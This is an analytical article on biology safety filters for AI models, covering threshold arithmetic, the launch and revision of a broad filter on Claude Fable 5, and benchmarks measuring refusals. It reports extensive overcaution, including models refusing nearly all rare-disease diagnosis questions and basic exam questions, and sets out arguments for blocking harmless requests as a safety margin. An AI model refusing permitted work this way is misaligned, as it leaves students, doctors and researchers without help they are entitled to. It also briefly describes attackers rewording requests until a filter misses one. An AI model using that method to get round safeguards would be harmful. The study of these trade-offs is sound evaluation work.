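The filter fires on about 1 per cent of the requests that are not clearly in scope. Boundary cases are only 2 per cent of the traffic but cause 87 per cent of the alarms. Someone who asks about football or tax will almost never trigger the filter, while a pharmacology student whose questions mostly lie near the boundary will trigger it about half the time.

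The measured error rates depend on how a tester counts the boundary cases, even though the filter's decisions stay the same. If the tester counts them all as outside the topic, only 8 per cent of the alarms are correct. Counting them all as inside raises that to 96 per cent, but the filter then misses 48 per cent of what it should catch. A tester who uses only clear examples will report that the filter misses 5 per cent and wrongly catches one harmless request in 2,000.

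When a topic is rare, false alarms can make up a large share of what a filter flags, even without boundary cases. Only one request in a thousand here is clearly in scope, so the 490 false alarms from clearly unrelated requests are a third of all alarms on clear cases. If the filter flagged 0.5 per cent of unrelated requests instead of 0.05 per cent, those false alarms would outnumber the correct ones by five to one.

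Based on the table, halving the error rate on clearly unrelated requests would remove only 2 per cent of the alarms. If the company instead rewrote its definition so that three-quarters of the boundary cases fell clearly outside it, and the filter learned the new rule as well as the old one, the filter would raise about two-thirds fewer alarms without missing more of the requests that were clearly in scope.

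### Moving the threshold

Classifiers typically give each request a score, and the filter blocks any request that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives and more false positives. Suppose the company lowers it until the filter catches 99 per cent of the requests clearly in scope, 80 per cent of the boundary cases and 0.5 per cent of the rest. The filter then blocks 40 more of the clearly in-scope requests, along with 6,000 more boundary cases and about 4,400 more unrelated requests. If the boundary cases are all harmless, the filter needlessly blocks about 260 more requests for each additional in-scope request it catches.

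Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful request through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper choice on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, or

p > B / (B + M)

If M is 1,000 times B, the company should block any request with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful. It would then block a request that is 99.5 per cent likely to be harmless. Such requests form a safety margin, which is probably harmless content that a company blocks on purpose because its filter cannot reliably distinguish it from harmful content.

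The case for a margin is stronger when a filter faces attackers, because they can choose their wording. If a filter misses 5 per cent of harmful requests and each rewording succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who tries 14 versions is more likely than not to get at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, since similar wordings tend to fail together, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

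The formula's weakness is that nobody can measure M for a biological attack. M depends on how bad the attack would be and how much one answer would contribute to it, and a tenfold change in the estimate moves the threshold about tenfold. B is easier to change. If a company passes a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, each false positive is less harmful, and the company can justify a wider margin.

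### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic took this approach when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 handled the blocked requests and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the biology filter because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real laboratory problems. One test involved a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Models of Fable's class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

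Anthropic reports that filters fired in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. An overall rate like this can mislead because it can hide a much higher rate within one topic. If 4 per cent of sessions involve biology and the filter interrupts all of them, along with 0.5 per cent of the others, the overall rate is still only about 4.5 per cent.

Independent tests showed a similar contrast. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with blocked questions passed to Opus 4.8 and once with them counted as failures. Counting them as failures lowered the model's overall index only from 75.1 to 74.9 per cent, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93 to 56 per cent.

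Anthropic later confirmed that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while the company refined the filter. Users grew impatient with the over-blocking, which The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes as a running joke.

In some of these blocks, the classifier applied its rule correctly. If the rule is to block nearly all biology, a filter that stops a homework question about cells is following it, and any fault lies in the rule. Anthropic counts such blocks as false positives because it judges them by whether the content is benign. The student gets the same notice whether the classifier or the rule is at fault, but training the classifier better would not have prevented these blocks.

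### The revision in August

Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules it learns from to tell restricted content from permitted content. Over several weeks, the company described benign uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. On August 7, it announced that Fable 5 could interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and teach biology with far fewer interruptions, and that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85 per cent in its own testing.

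If the new filter misses no more than the June filter did, that figure implies that at least 85 per cent of the earlier biology fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic no longer wanted to block.

But Anthropic has since described the same improvement differently. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the 85 per cent drop applies to fallbacks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, not to all biology fallbacks. Suppose 1,000 fallbacks were split evenly between such requests and professional research, which the filter still blocks. An 85 per cent drop in the elementary half would leave 575 fallbacks, an overall drop of about 43 per cent. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the original fallbacks came from elementary requests.

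Anthropic did not publish the number of fallbacks before or after the change, the share of them that were benign, or the size of the remaining safety margin. Most importantly, it did not publish the miss rate. It stated that it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, which could mean 90 per cent of the time or 99.9. A company could also cut fallbacks by 85 per cent by raising the threshold and missing more harmful content. The rewritten rules make that an unlikely explanation here, but outsiders would need the miss rates to rule it out.

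With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session by the cybersecurity filter in its coding tool. Part of the drop came from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier filter had blocked. A narrower rule and a more accurate classifier both reduce interventions, and a single percentage does not separate their effects.

### The filters on Fable 5.2

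The filters remain on the current model, Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, it still passes a large fraction of dual-use biology requests to another model, including those on virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. Another filter covers a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. If someone tries to extract the model's reasoning, no other model answers.

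The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger one without typing anything about biology. Someone who uploads a paper on snake venom and asks for help with its footnotes might see a fallback.

A student's question about how venom research led to captopril, a blood-pressure drug, is a good boundary case under the present rules. Anthropic wants Fable to help people learn biology but lists toxicology among the subjects it restricts, and the question involves both.

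A mistaken block can also cost money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter stops before the model produces any output, but not for those its cybersecurity filter stops at that stage. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. Anthropic explains that its false positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and language-model development, but it does not publish the rates.

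### What the June filter refused

The most detailed outside evidence concerns the filter before its revision. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 6,845 questions from eight medical benchmarks, recording refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
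|---|---|---|
| RareBench: diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA: images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA: findings of research papers | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA: US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA: specialist exams, text | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA: specialist exams, images | 400 | 8.0% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE: radiology images | 429 | 0% |

Fable 5 refused 28 per cent of the questions overall, but its rate on each benchmark was well above or below that. The other models refused none of the RareBench questions and at most 0.4 per cent on the other text benchmarks. Difficulty does not explain Fable's refusals on the licensing exam. It missed 258 questions, mostly because it refused them, and the other three models all answered 215 of those correctly.

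Most refusals on the licensing exam were in Step 1, which covers basic science such as physiology and pharmacology. Step 1 made up 92 per cent of the refused questions and 45 per cent of the answered ones. The filter blocked about 30 per cent of Step 1 questions and 3 per cent of the more clinical ones. The rates were nearly the same on the specialist exam with images, at about 29 per cent for basic science and 4 per cent for everything else.

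Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's biology filter caused the refusals. The board-exam questions did not resemble the weapons-related research that Anthropic had described, and the refusal rates were far above 5 per cent. The researchers also found no sign of the fallback to Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had announced. Fable 5 was listed as the responding model in all 1,945 refusals.

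Anthropic's statement in August resolves most of this. A filter built to stop almost all biology would stop exam questions about receptors and antibodies, and Anthropic had already written in June that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back. The 5 per cent figure was an average over all sessions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with biology. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no fallback because they used the API, the interface through which software developers reach the model. Anthropic explains that a blocked API request gets a refusal unless the developer has configured a fallback.

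It is unclear why the filter let through so much of the licensing exam and almost none of RareBench. The gap between basic science and clinical questions suggests that the classifier treated much of clinical medicine as a separate topic from biology. RareBench does not fit that explanation well, because its questions are also clinical. They list a patient's symptoms and ask for ten possible diagnoses.

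### Three patients with Marfan syndrome

The RareBench prompt asked the model to act as a clinical decision support system and described the patient's "phenotype features", a term from genetics. Okonkwo and colleagues tried a plainer prompt on the 1,115 cases the model had refused, asking only for the most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them and answered 104.

Refusal rates also varied by the collection a case came from. The rate was 99.7 per cent for RAMEDIS, where the refused cases that Okonkwo and colleagues reviewed were mostly severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, and 48.8 per cent for HMS, whose answered cases were nearly all autoimmune diseases in adults. Okonkwo and colleagues wrongly attribute these rates to the original prompt, which produced at most seven answers. The published rates imply 104 answered cases, exactly the number the plainer prompt produced.

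Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that wording made little difference, since only 9 per cent of the refused cases got an answer when the prompt was reworded. But the share was 42 of 82 for the autoimmune cases in HMS and 2 of 624 for the metabolic cases in RAMEDIS. We would expect this difference if the autoimmune cases scored just above the filter's threshold and the metabolic ones far above it. Okonkwo and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some refused cases might also have got an answer on a second attempt without any rewording.

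A threshold could also explain their strangest example. One collection included three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue. Fable 5 answered two and refused the other. The prompts listed symptoms without naming the disease, so the classifier was probably judging three different texts. If all three scored close to the threshold, a few symptoms could have put them on different sides of it. Users would see only that the model refused one of three cases of the same disease.

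### Ordinary questions that look dangerous

A better definition can keep many harmless requests from being blocked, as Anthropic's revision did, but it can only use differences that appear in the text. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) measured how closely ordinary virology questions resemble hazardous ones inside Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model. The study used 166 exam-style virology questions and a standard benchmark of hazardous biology knowledge, and recorded how the model represented each question internally just before answering.

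The model represents a question at that stage as a list of 5,120 numbers. Lee and colleagues reduced these lists to the two dimensions along which the questions varied most, and drew a boundary around 90 per cent of the hazardous questions. The boundary also enclosed 43 per cent of the ordinary virology questions, so a filter based only on this boundary would block those too.

The overlap is probably smaller than that. Questions that coincide in two dimensions may be well separated in the other 5,118, just as two aircraft at different heights can share a point on a map. Lee and colleagues also showed that training can use some of those differences. Ordinary refusal training made the model refuse 97 of the 166 virology questions. They then trained a model to refuse hazardous questions but answer them when a hidden marker was present, so that it had to learn what it was refusing. Without the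 marker, it refused 33 virology questions.

Part of this gain came from the models refusing less in general. When they had to write out their answers instead of choosing from a list, the new method cut refusals of virology questions from 48 to 30 per cent, but it also cut refusals of hazardous questions from 95 to 88 per cent.

A sharper definition and a better classifier should both help with virology. A definition could separate explaining how a vaccine works from troubleshooting the growth of a dangerous virus, but it would not help where a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same troubleshooting. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that skilled attackers disguise their work as ordinary research.

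### Knowing who is asking

Information about the user can help distinguish researchers from attackers, which changes p, the chance that a request is harmful, in the formula for blocking. Suppose M is 5,000 times B, so the company should block any request with more than a 0.02 per cent chance of being harmful. If one in 1,000 of the unknown people who ask a certain virology question means harm, the filter should block the question. If checks on identity and employer reduce that to one in 100,000, the company should answer it.

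AI companies have started to do this. Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different filters, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by the time it released Fable 5.1. Anthropic had already exempted some users of earlier models from its classifiers after manually checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information.

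OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Applicants to the program must prove their identity and affiliation, and have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

Verification establishes who holds an account, not what each request is for. A verified employee can misuse access, or someone else can obtain the employee's password and misuse it. Verification also favours people backed by an institution. A university laboratory can document its purpose and security, but a student, a parent of a child with a rare disease or an independent researcher may have nothing suitable to submit. The public filter still has to be accurate for these users.

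### How wide the filter should be

The strongest argument for a broad filter is that missing a dangerous request can do far more harm than blocking a harmless one. Anthropic concluded from its tests that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. If that is right, even a small chance of enabling an attack could outweigh a great many interrupted homework questions. A broad filter is also quicker to build than a precise one, which let Anthropic sooner serve everyone whose work had nothing to do with biology.

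The problem is likely to persist. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that newer models keep improving on tasks relevant to biological risk, even when refusals count against their scores. As a model becomes more capable, M rises, so the threshold for the same doubtful request should be lower.

A broad filter protects only where the restricted model knows something an attacker could not easily get elsewhere. On the licensing exam, Opus 4.8 answered 95.0 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-5 96.0 per cent. Keeping Fable 5 from explaining physiology to medical students therefore withheld almost nothing from an attacker. The only plausible benefit was a safety margin in case a dangerous request could pass for an elementary one. The August revision suggests that Anthropic did not need most of that margin once it had better rules.

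Judging by the same scores, a medical student whose blocked question went to Opus 4.8 would usually have got a correct answer, so such blocks can do little harm when the fallback works. The loss was greater for rare diseases. Opus 4.8 put the right diagnosis first in 27 per cent of RareBench cases. Fable 5 did so in 39 per cent of the 104 cases it answered under the plainer prompt, although those cases may have been easier than the rest. No fallback was in place through the API, so a doctor's software would have received no diagnosis when a question was blocked.

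It was reasonable for Anthropic to launch with a broad filter as a temporary measure, given what it believed about the model and the availability of a capable substitute. The case for keeping the filter broad is weaker because it depends on how many dangerous requests the extra breadth catches. Anthropic could show this by publishing the catch rate for clearly harmful requests before and after each revision, with separate rates for boundary cases and for content inside the safety margin.

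## Judging refusals when the right answer is disputed

Suppose a company tests two models, one cautious and one permissive, on 100 biology prompts. Ten experts review every prompt. They agree that a model should refuse 40 and answer another 40, and they split on the other 20. Both models match the experts on the 80 settled prompts. The cautious model refuses all 20 disputed prompts, and the permissive model answers them all.

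If most of the experts favour refusal on 11 of the disputed prompts and an answer on the other 9, scoring by majority vote gives the cautious model 91 per cent and the permissive model 89. The gap arises because the models follow different policies on disputed prompts, and refusing happened to match the majority on two more prompts than answering did. Neither model was better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones, although a reader would probably conclude from the scores that the cautious model was slightly better.

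Even the ranking of the models is nearly arbitrary. If experts in general are evenly split on each disputed prompt, the majority depends on who sits on the panel. With a new panel, and tied votes broken at random, the cautious and permissive models would each come out ahead about 41 per cent of the time.

A single score can also make a serious mistake look like a difference in policy. A model that refused all the disputed prompts but answered two prompts that every expert thought dangerous would score 89 per cent, the same as the permissive model, which made no such mistake.

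Reporting the two groups of prompts separately avoids these problems. Each model gets 80 out of 80 on the settled prompts. On the disputed ones, the cautious model refuses 20 of 20 and the permissive model refuses none. A buyer can then see that the models differ only in their policy on disputed prompts.

### Five ways to get one number

Researchers who want a single score have several alternatives to the majority vote. To compare them, suppose the experts split six to four on every disputed prompt.

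| Method | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 91 | 89 |
| Adjudicator who would refuse 16 of the 20 | 96 | 84 |
| Dropping disputed prompts | 100 | 100 |
| Average share of experts who agree | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| Disagreement deconvolution | about 90.3 | about 89.7 |

A majority vote counts a prompt that split raters six to four the same as one they all agreed on. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives an example of two texts that get the same label, although raters lean much more clearly towards "toxic" on one of them.

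Adjudication helps when the disagreement comes from a mistake, for example if four experts did not notice that a protein named in the prompt is a toxin. If the experts understood the prompt but differ over how much risk is acceptable, the adjudicator only adds another opinion, and that opinion decides the label. An adjudicator who would refuse 4 of the 20 prompts instead of 16 would reverse the scores in the table, and the published labels would look equally certain with either adjudicator.

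Dropping the disputed prompts means the test no longer covers borderline cases. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that this discards the hardest cases, which the deployed system still has to handle, and hides views that users still hold. Leaving these prompts out of the main score does no harm if the company also publishes how many there were and how the model responded to them.

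Another method gives a model partial credit equal to the share of experts who agree with its decision. This gives minority views some weight and limits scores to 92, in line with the earlier arithmetic on agreement ceilings. But the score barely reflects how models handle disputed prompts. One model refuses all of them and the other refuses none, yet their scores differ by less than half a point.

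Some researchers instead ask a model for a probability and compare it with the spread of votes. A model that gave a 60 per cent probability of "refuse" to each prompt that six of the ten experts voted to refuse would match their votes exactly. Gordon and colleagues point out that a deployed system usually has to make one decision. On these prompts, the user gets either a refusal, which four of the experts will think is wrong, or an answer, which six will think is wrong.

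### Separating opinions from slips

Gordon and colleagues designed the disagreement deconvolution to remove annotators' slips while keeping their settled opinions. They define an annotator's primary label as the one the annotator would give most often if they labelled the same text many times, attentively and without remembering their earlier answers. The method estimates how many annotators hold each primary label and scores the model against those estimates.

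It starts with texts that the same person labelled twice. Let r be the share of such pairs in which the two labels differ, and f the chance that any one label differs from the annotator's primary label. For a yes-or-no question, two labels differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so

r = 2f(1 − f)

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If p is the share of annotators who said yes, the estimated share whose primary label is yes is

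q = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

The method sets q to 0 if the formula gives a negative number, and to 1 if it gives a number above 1. Finally, it draws a new set of labels from the adjusted shares, at least ten per text, and calculates the usual scores against them.

Gordon and colleagues give the example of a comment that six people called toxic and four did not. On comments with that much disagreement, people contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, which gives an f of about 0.18. Adjusting for this changes the split from 60–40 to roughly 65–35. If people never contradicted themselves, the split would stay at 60–40. If f were 0.4 or more, the minority would disappear, as in a majority vote. The method's result therefore always falls between a majority vote and counting every vote as given.

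The adjustment greatly changed some results. On a large collection of comments labelled for toxicity, a classifier scored 0.97 against majority labels but 0.73 against primary labels. On this scale, 1 means ranking every toxic comment above every harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. An imaginary classifier that always gave the majority label would also have scored only 0.73 against primary labels. For deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses, the imaginary classifier would still have been right 99.7 per cent of the time, because people rarely disagree about that.

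The method counts a consistent mistake as an opinion, since someone who always misreads the policy the same way has a stable primary label. It also assumes each person has one preferred answer. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a person who wavers might accept either answer, and that the method gives every error the same weight, however serious.

The researchers' own check suggests that the correction is only partial. For 577 comments, at least one person had given three or more labels, so the researchers could observe that person's most common answer. Applying the method to single labels closed about 27 per cent of the gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy based on those most common answers.

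If biology experts were as inconsistent as the people who labelled the toxic comments, the method would put the cautious and permissive models 0.6 points apart. It dilutes the effect of borderline prompts on the scores almost as much as averaging the raw votes does. It would be more useful for examining the 20 disputed prompts, because disagreement that remains after the correction probably isn't due to carelessness.

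### BioTIER: only prompts that experts agree on

Three biology benchmarks from 2026 handle disputed prompts differently. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts wrote 542 prompts. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and was included only if the reviewers reached consensus.

A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from an ordinary user. Of these, 249 concern rare knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain a dangerous live pathogen, and 149 concern dual-use research methods. A model should answer the other 144, many of which are harmless questions about risky subjects such as virology or the history of bioweapons.

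The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. On the prompts a model should refuse, scores ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the prompts they should answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent. Its needless refusals, like those of Claude Opus 4.7, were mostly of harmless questions about risky subjects.

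The consensus requirement makes these errors credible, since no reviewer thought the model was right. It also keeps prompts like the 20 disputed ones out of BioTIER. When experts disagree about a prompt, they either reword it until they agree or leave it out. The cautious and permissive models in the example would both get full marks on such a test, so a company choosing between them would not learn how they differ. A benchmark built by consensus should at least report how many candidate prompts failed because the reviewers disagreed.

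The missing prompts also weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on July 2, a few weeks after the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro now refused 73.5 per cent of the prompts it should refuse, up from 45.5, and still answered nearly all the harmless ones. They take this as evidence that a model can become safer without becoming less useful, which holds for the prompts in the test. But a stricter filter is likely to block disputed requests before ones that every expert considers harmless, so much of the loss of usefulness to researchers may have been on disputed requests, which BioTIER leaves out.

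Agreement among 15 experts also doesn't mean that everyone who has to set a policy would agree. One theme in the catastrophe group accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. Marshall and colleagues call this a blind spot, and they may be right. But when companies with very different policies all allow something, they may have considered it and judged it less dangerous than the experts did. Marshall and colleagues withheld the theme's name for safety, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

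The target score also depends on who is using the model. Marshall and colleagues recommend answering the 149 dual-use prompts for verified scientists. A model that followed this advice perfectly for a verified scientist would score 63 per cent on the prompts labelled for refusal, because its answers to the dual-use prompts would count as errors.

### RefusalBench: labels from a database

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) avoided expert disagreement by taking its labels from databases. It has 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins, and the prompts in a set give the same task with different targets. In one set, each prompt asks for a protein that will bind tightly to a different target: a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*.

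A prompt is "benign" if its target is the human protein. It is "borderline" if the target comes from an organism that requires high-level containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. It is "dual-use" if the target comes from an organism that is on the US list of restricted agents or requires the highest level of containment, or if a protein database tags the target as a toxin.

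Weidener and colleagues ran each prompt five times on 19 models, all now at least half a year old. They argue that refusal rate is a misleading measure of safety, since a model can raise it by refusing everything. Instead they use Youden's J, which is the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. It is 1 for a model that refuses all the dual-use prompts and none of the benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often.

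| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | Control refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

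Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but ranked 13th by J, because it refused prompts about human proteins almost as often as prompts about toxins. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more often than Opus 4.6, but nearly all the extra refusals were on benign prompts, since Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt.

The last column comes from a separate control of 15 prompts, all requests for practical help in making something more harmful, with no stated defensive or medical purpose. Weidener and colleagues expected a well-designed model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the time, and eight models did. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused once in 75 attempts, so careful judgment that the research was legitimate cannot explain their low refusal rates on the main test.

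The control also shows how much J depends on policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a poor J of 0.13 because it refused few dual-use prompts, but its J rises to 0.92 if the control prompts replace them in the calculation. Gemini seems to recognise plainly harmful requests and help with most of the others, which is the permissive model's policy. Grok comes first in both calculations, but it refused 82 per cent of the dual-use prompts. A company that regards those prompts as legitimate research would count these refusals as mistakes, which neither version of J does.

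Nobody judged whether a model should refuse each of Weidener and colleagues' dual-use prompts. A database can show that a protein is a toxin, but not what refusing a prompt about it would prevent. Weidener and colleagues concede that experts would have to decide which refusals of borderline prompts were warranted. Experts would also have to judge refusals of the dual-use prompts, since a protein that binds to a toxin may be an antidote.

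### BioSecBench-Refusal: no single correct answer

The third benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), includes a request to design an antidote of that kind, using peptides that would bind to a toxin from cobra venom. The benchmark classes this as routine because similar work on antivenom has been published. RefusalBench's rules would class it as dual-use because the target is a toxin. A model that refused would gain credit on RefusalBench, but *BioSecBench-Refusal* would count the refusal as blocking legitimate research.

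The benchmark has 61 routine tasks, each adapted from published research, and 46 "red-team" tasks that conceal a hazard. In one red-team task, the user asks how to produce a protein described in an attached file, and only someone who analyses the sequence will discover that the protein is toxic. Fourteen experts wrote the tasks and reviewed them among themselves.

Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use files and tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the dangerous, red-team tasks. Combinations that refused more of the routine tasks also tended to refuse more of the red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Most combinations refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks.

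Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model had done any reasoning. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4 per cent. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to the wording of a request. The correlation between refusals of routine and red-team tasks does not establish this alone, because filters that judged the biology equally well but had different thresholds would also produce it. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, but it partly results from the study's design, because the routine tasks often contain alarming words and the experts wrote the red-team tasks to avoid them.

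The correlation does show that a high catch rate is hard to interpret by itself. If a company advertised that its model refused 62 per cent of the hidden hazards, a reader would still need the model's refusal rate on routine tasks to know whether it had recognised any of them.

Unlike the other two groups, Wintermute and colleagues do not claim to know how often a model should refuse. They write that a refusal test in biosecurity "has no single correct answer", and that even an ideal model might refuse some of the routine tasks. How strict a model should be depends on the law, the users and the other safeguards in place. They use the refusal rate on routine tasks to measure strictness, which each developer may set differently.

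They also tested recognition on its own by asking models whether someone should accept a task, and why. A refusal counted as correct only if the model gave a reason that matched one chosen by a human reviewer. In this test, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5 to 19.6 per cent of the red-team tasks, compared with 13 per cent when asked to do them. Filters blocked many of the requests, so the sample was small and the improvement may be due to chance.

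### More prompts or more experts

Experts' time is expensive, so a test designer has to choose between having a few experts judge many prompts and having many experts judge a few. Studies of this choice seem to contradict each other.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers is to collect one label on each of as many items as possible. Labelling a new item helps average out labelling errors and also tests the classifiers on something new, whereas a second label on the same item only reduces the error in that item's label. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar result from experiments in which people rated documents, where judging each document once gave more stable rankings than judging half as many documents twice.

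Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They simulated ratings of toxic and offensive texts and found that even five to ten ratings per item were often too few to compare two models reliably. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could work better than collecting fewer ratings on more items.

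The best balance between more items and more ratings per item depended on how the models were scored. More ratings per item helped when the score measured how far a model's answers were from the average human rating, because that average was uncertain. If the score only counted how often one model came closer than the other, it was better to have more items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on categorical labels, found that about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough, usually with more than ten people rating each item.

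These simulations treated every rating as independent, but a strict rater may be strict on every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for such habits. For DICES, the collection of chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, the best number of raters per conversation then rose from 40 to 100.

For refusals, the number of experts needed per prompt depends on what the company wants to learn. One is enough to compare two models on prompts that have a right answer, but finding disputed prompts requires labels from at least two. If experts overall split 60 to 40 on each of the 20 disputed prompts, a panel of three will be unanimous on about six of them and report those as settled. A panel of five will be unanimous on about two.

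A company can save money by asking five experts about all 100 prompts, then asking ten more only about the prompts that drew any dissent. If the 80 settled prompts are unanimous, this takes about 680 judgments, compared with 1,500 for a panel of 15 on every prompt. The company would still misclassify about two disputed prompts as settled, so it should check a few of the apparently unanimous ones with a larger panel.

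### What a refusal report should contain

A report should begin by stating which version of the policy its labels follow, because a refusal can be correct under one version and wrong under the next. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules for Claude Fable 5, many previously correct blocks of the same questions became false positives.

The date matters for the same reason. When Marshall and colleagues retested their four models with the same prompts and grading, GPT-5.5's score on dangerous prompts had fallen by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12. The report should also distinguish refusals by a filter from refusals by the model, since the company would have to fix them in different places.

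Agreement among the experts should be reported separately for each category, along with the number of experts and their votes on each prompt, so that the company can see which definition needs improving.

The report should put results on settled and disputed prompts in separate tables. For settled prompts, it should give the number of dangerous requests the model answered and the number of harmless ones it refused, both of which are errors. For disputed prompts, it should give the share the model refused, without calling either refusing or answering an error.

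Evaluations need to report partial answers separately from refusals and full answers. In RefusalBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17 per cent of the dual-use prompts, but it gave a hedged or incomplete answer to another 64 per cent. BioTIER counts such an answer as a failure to refuse if it contains what the user asked for. Whether a partial answer is a sensible compromise or a harmful answer with a warning added depends on what the model left out, so experts have to read some of them.

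The report should state how bad it assumes each kind of error is and how common each kind of request is. Suppose one model's only errors are answering 2 of the 40 dangerous prompts, and another's only errors are refusing 10 of the 40 harmless ones. The first model is better if all errors are equally bad, but the second is better if answering a dangerous prompt is more than five times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

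That calculation assumes that half of all requests are dangerous, as in the settled part of the test. If only one in 1,000 real requests is dangerous, the model that refuses a quarter of harmless requests is better only if a dangerous answer is at least about 5,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. Readers who disagree with the company's assumptions can redo the calculation if the report gives both error rates.

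### Applying a rule and choosing it

A developer might object that it does not need experts to agree. Because it is responsible for its product, it may decide to refuse every request to design a protein that binds to a toxin, even if half the field thinks this is excessive. Under that rule, the disputed prompts have right answers. If the rule requires refusal on all 20, the cautious model scores 100 per cent and the permissive model 80, and the gap measures a real failure to follow instructions.

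The objection is correct about whether a model applies the rule, as Röttger and colleagues argued for annotators. But a model could score 100 per cent for following a bad rule, such as one against answering any question about biology.

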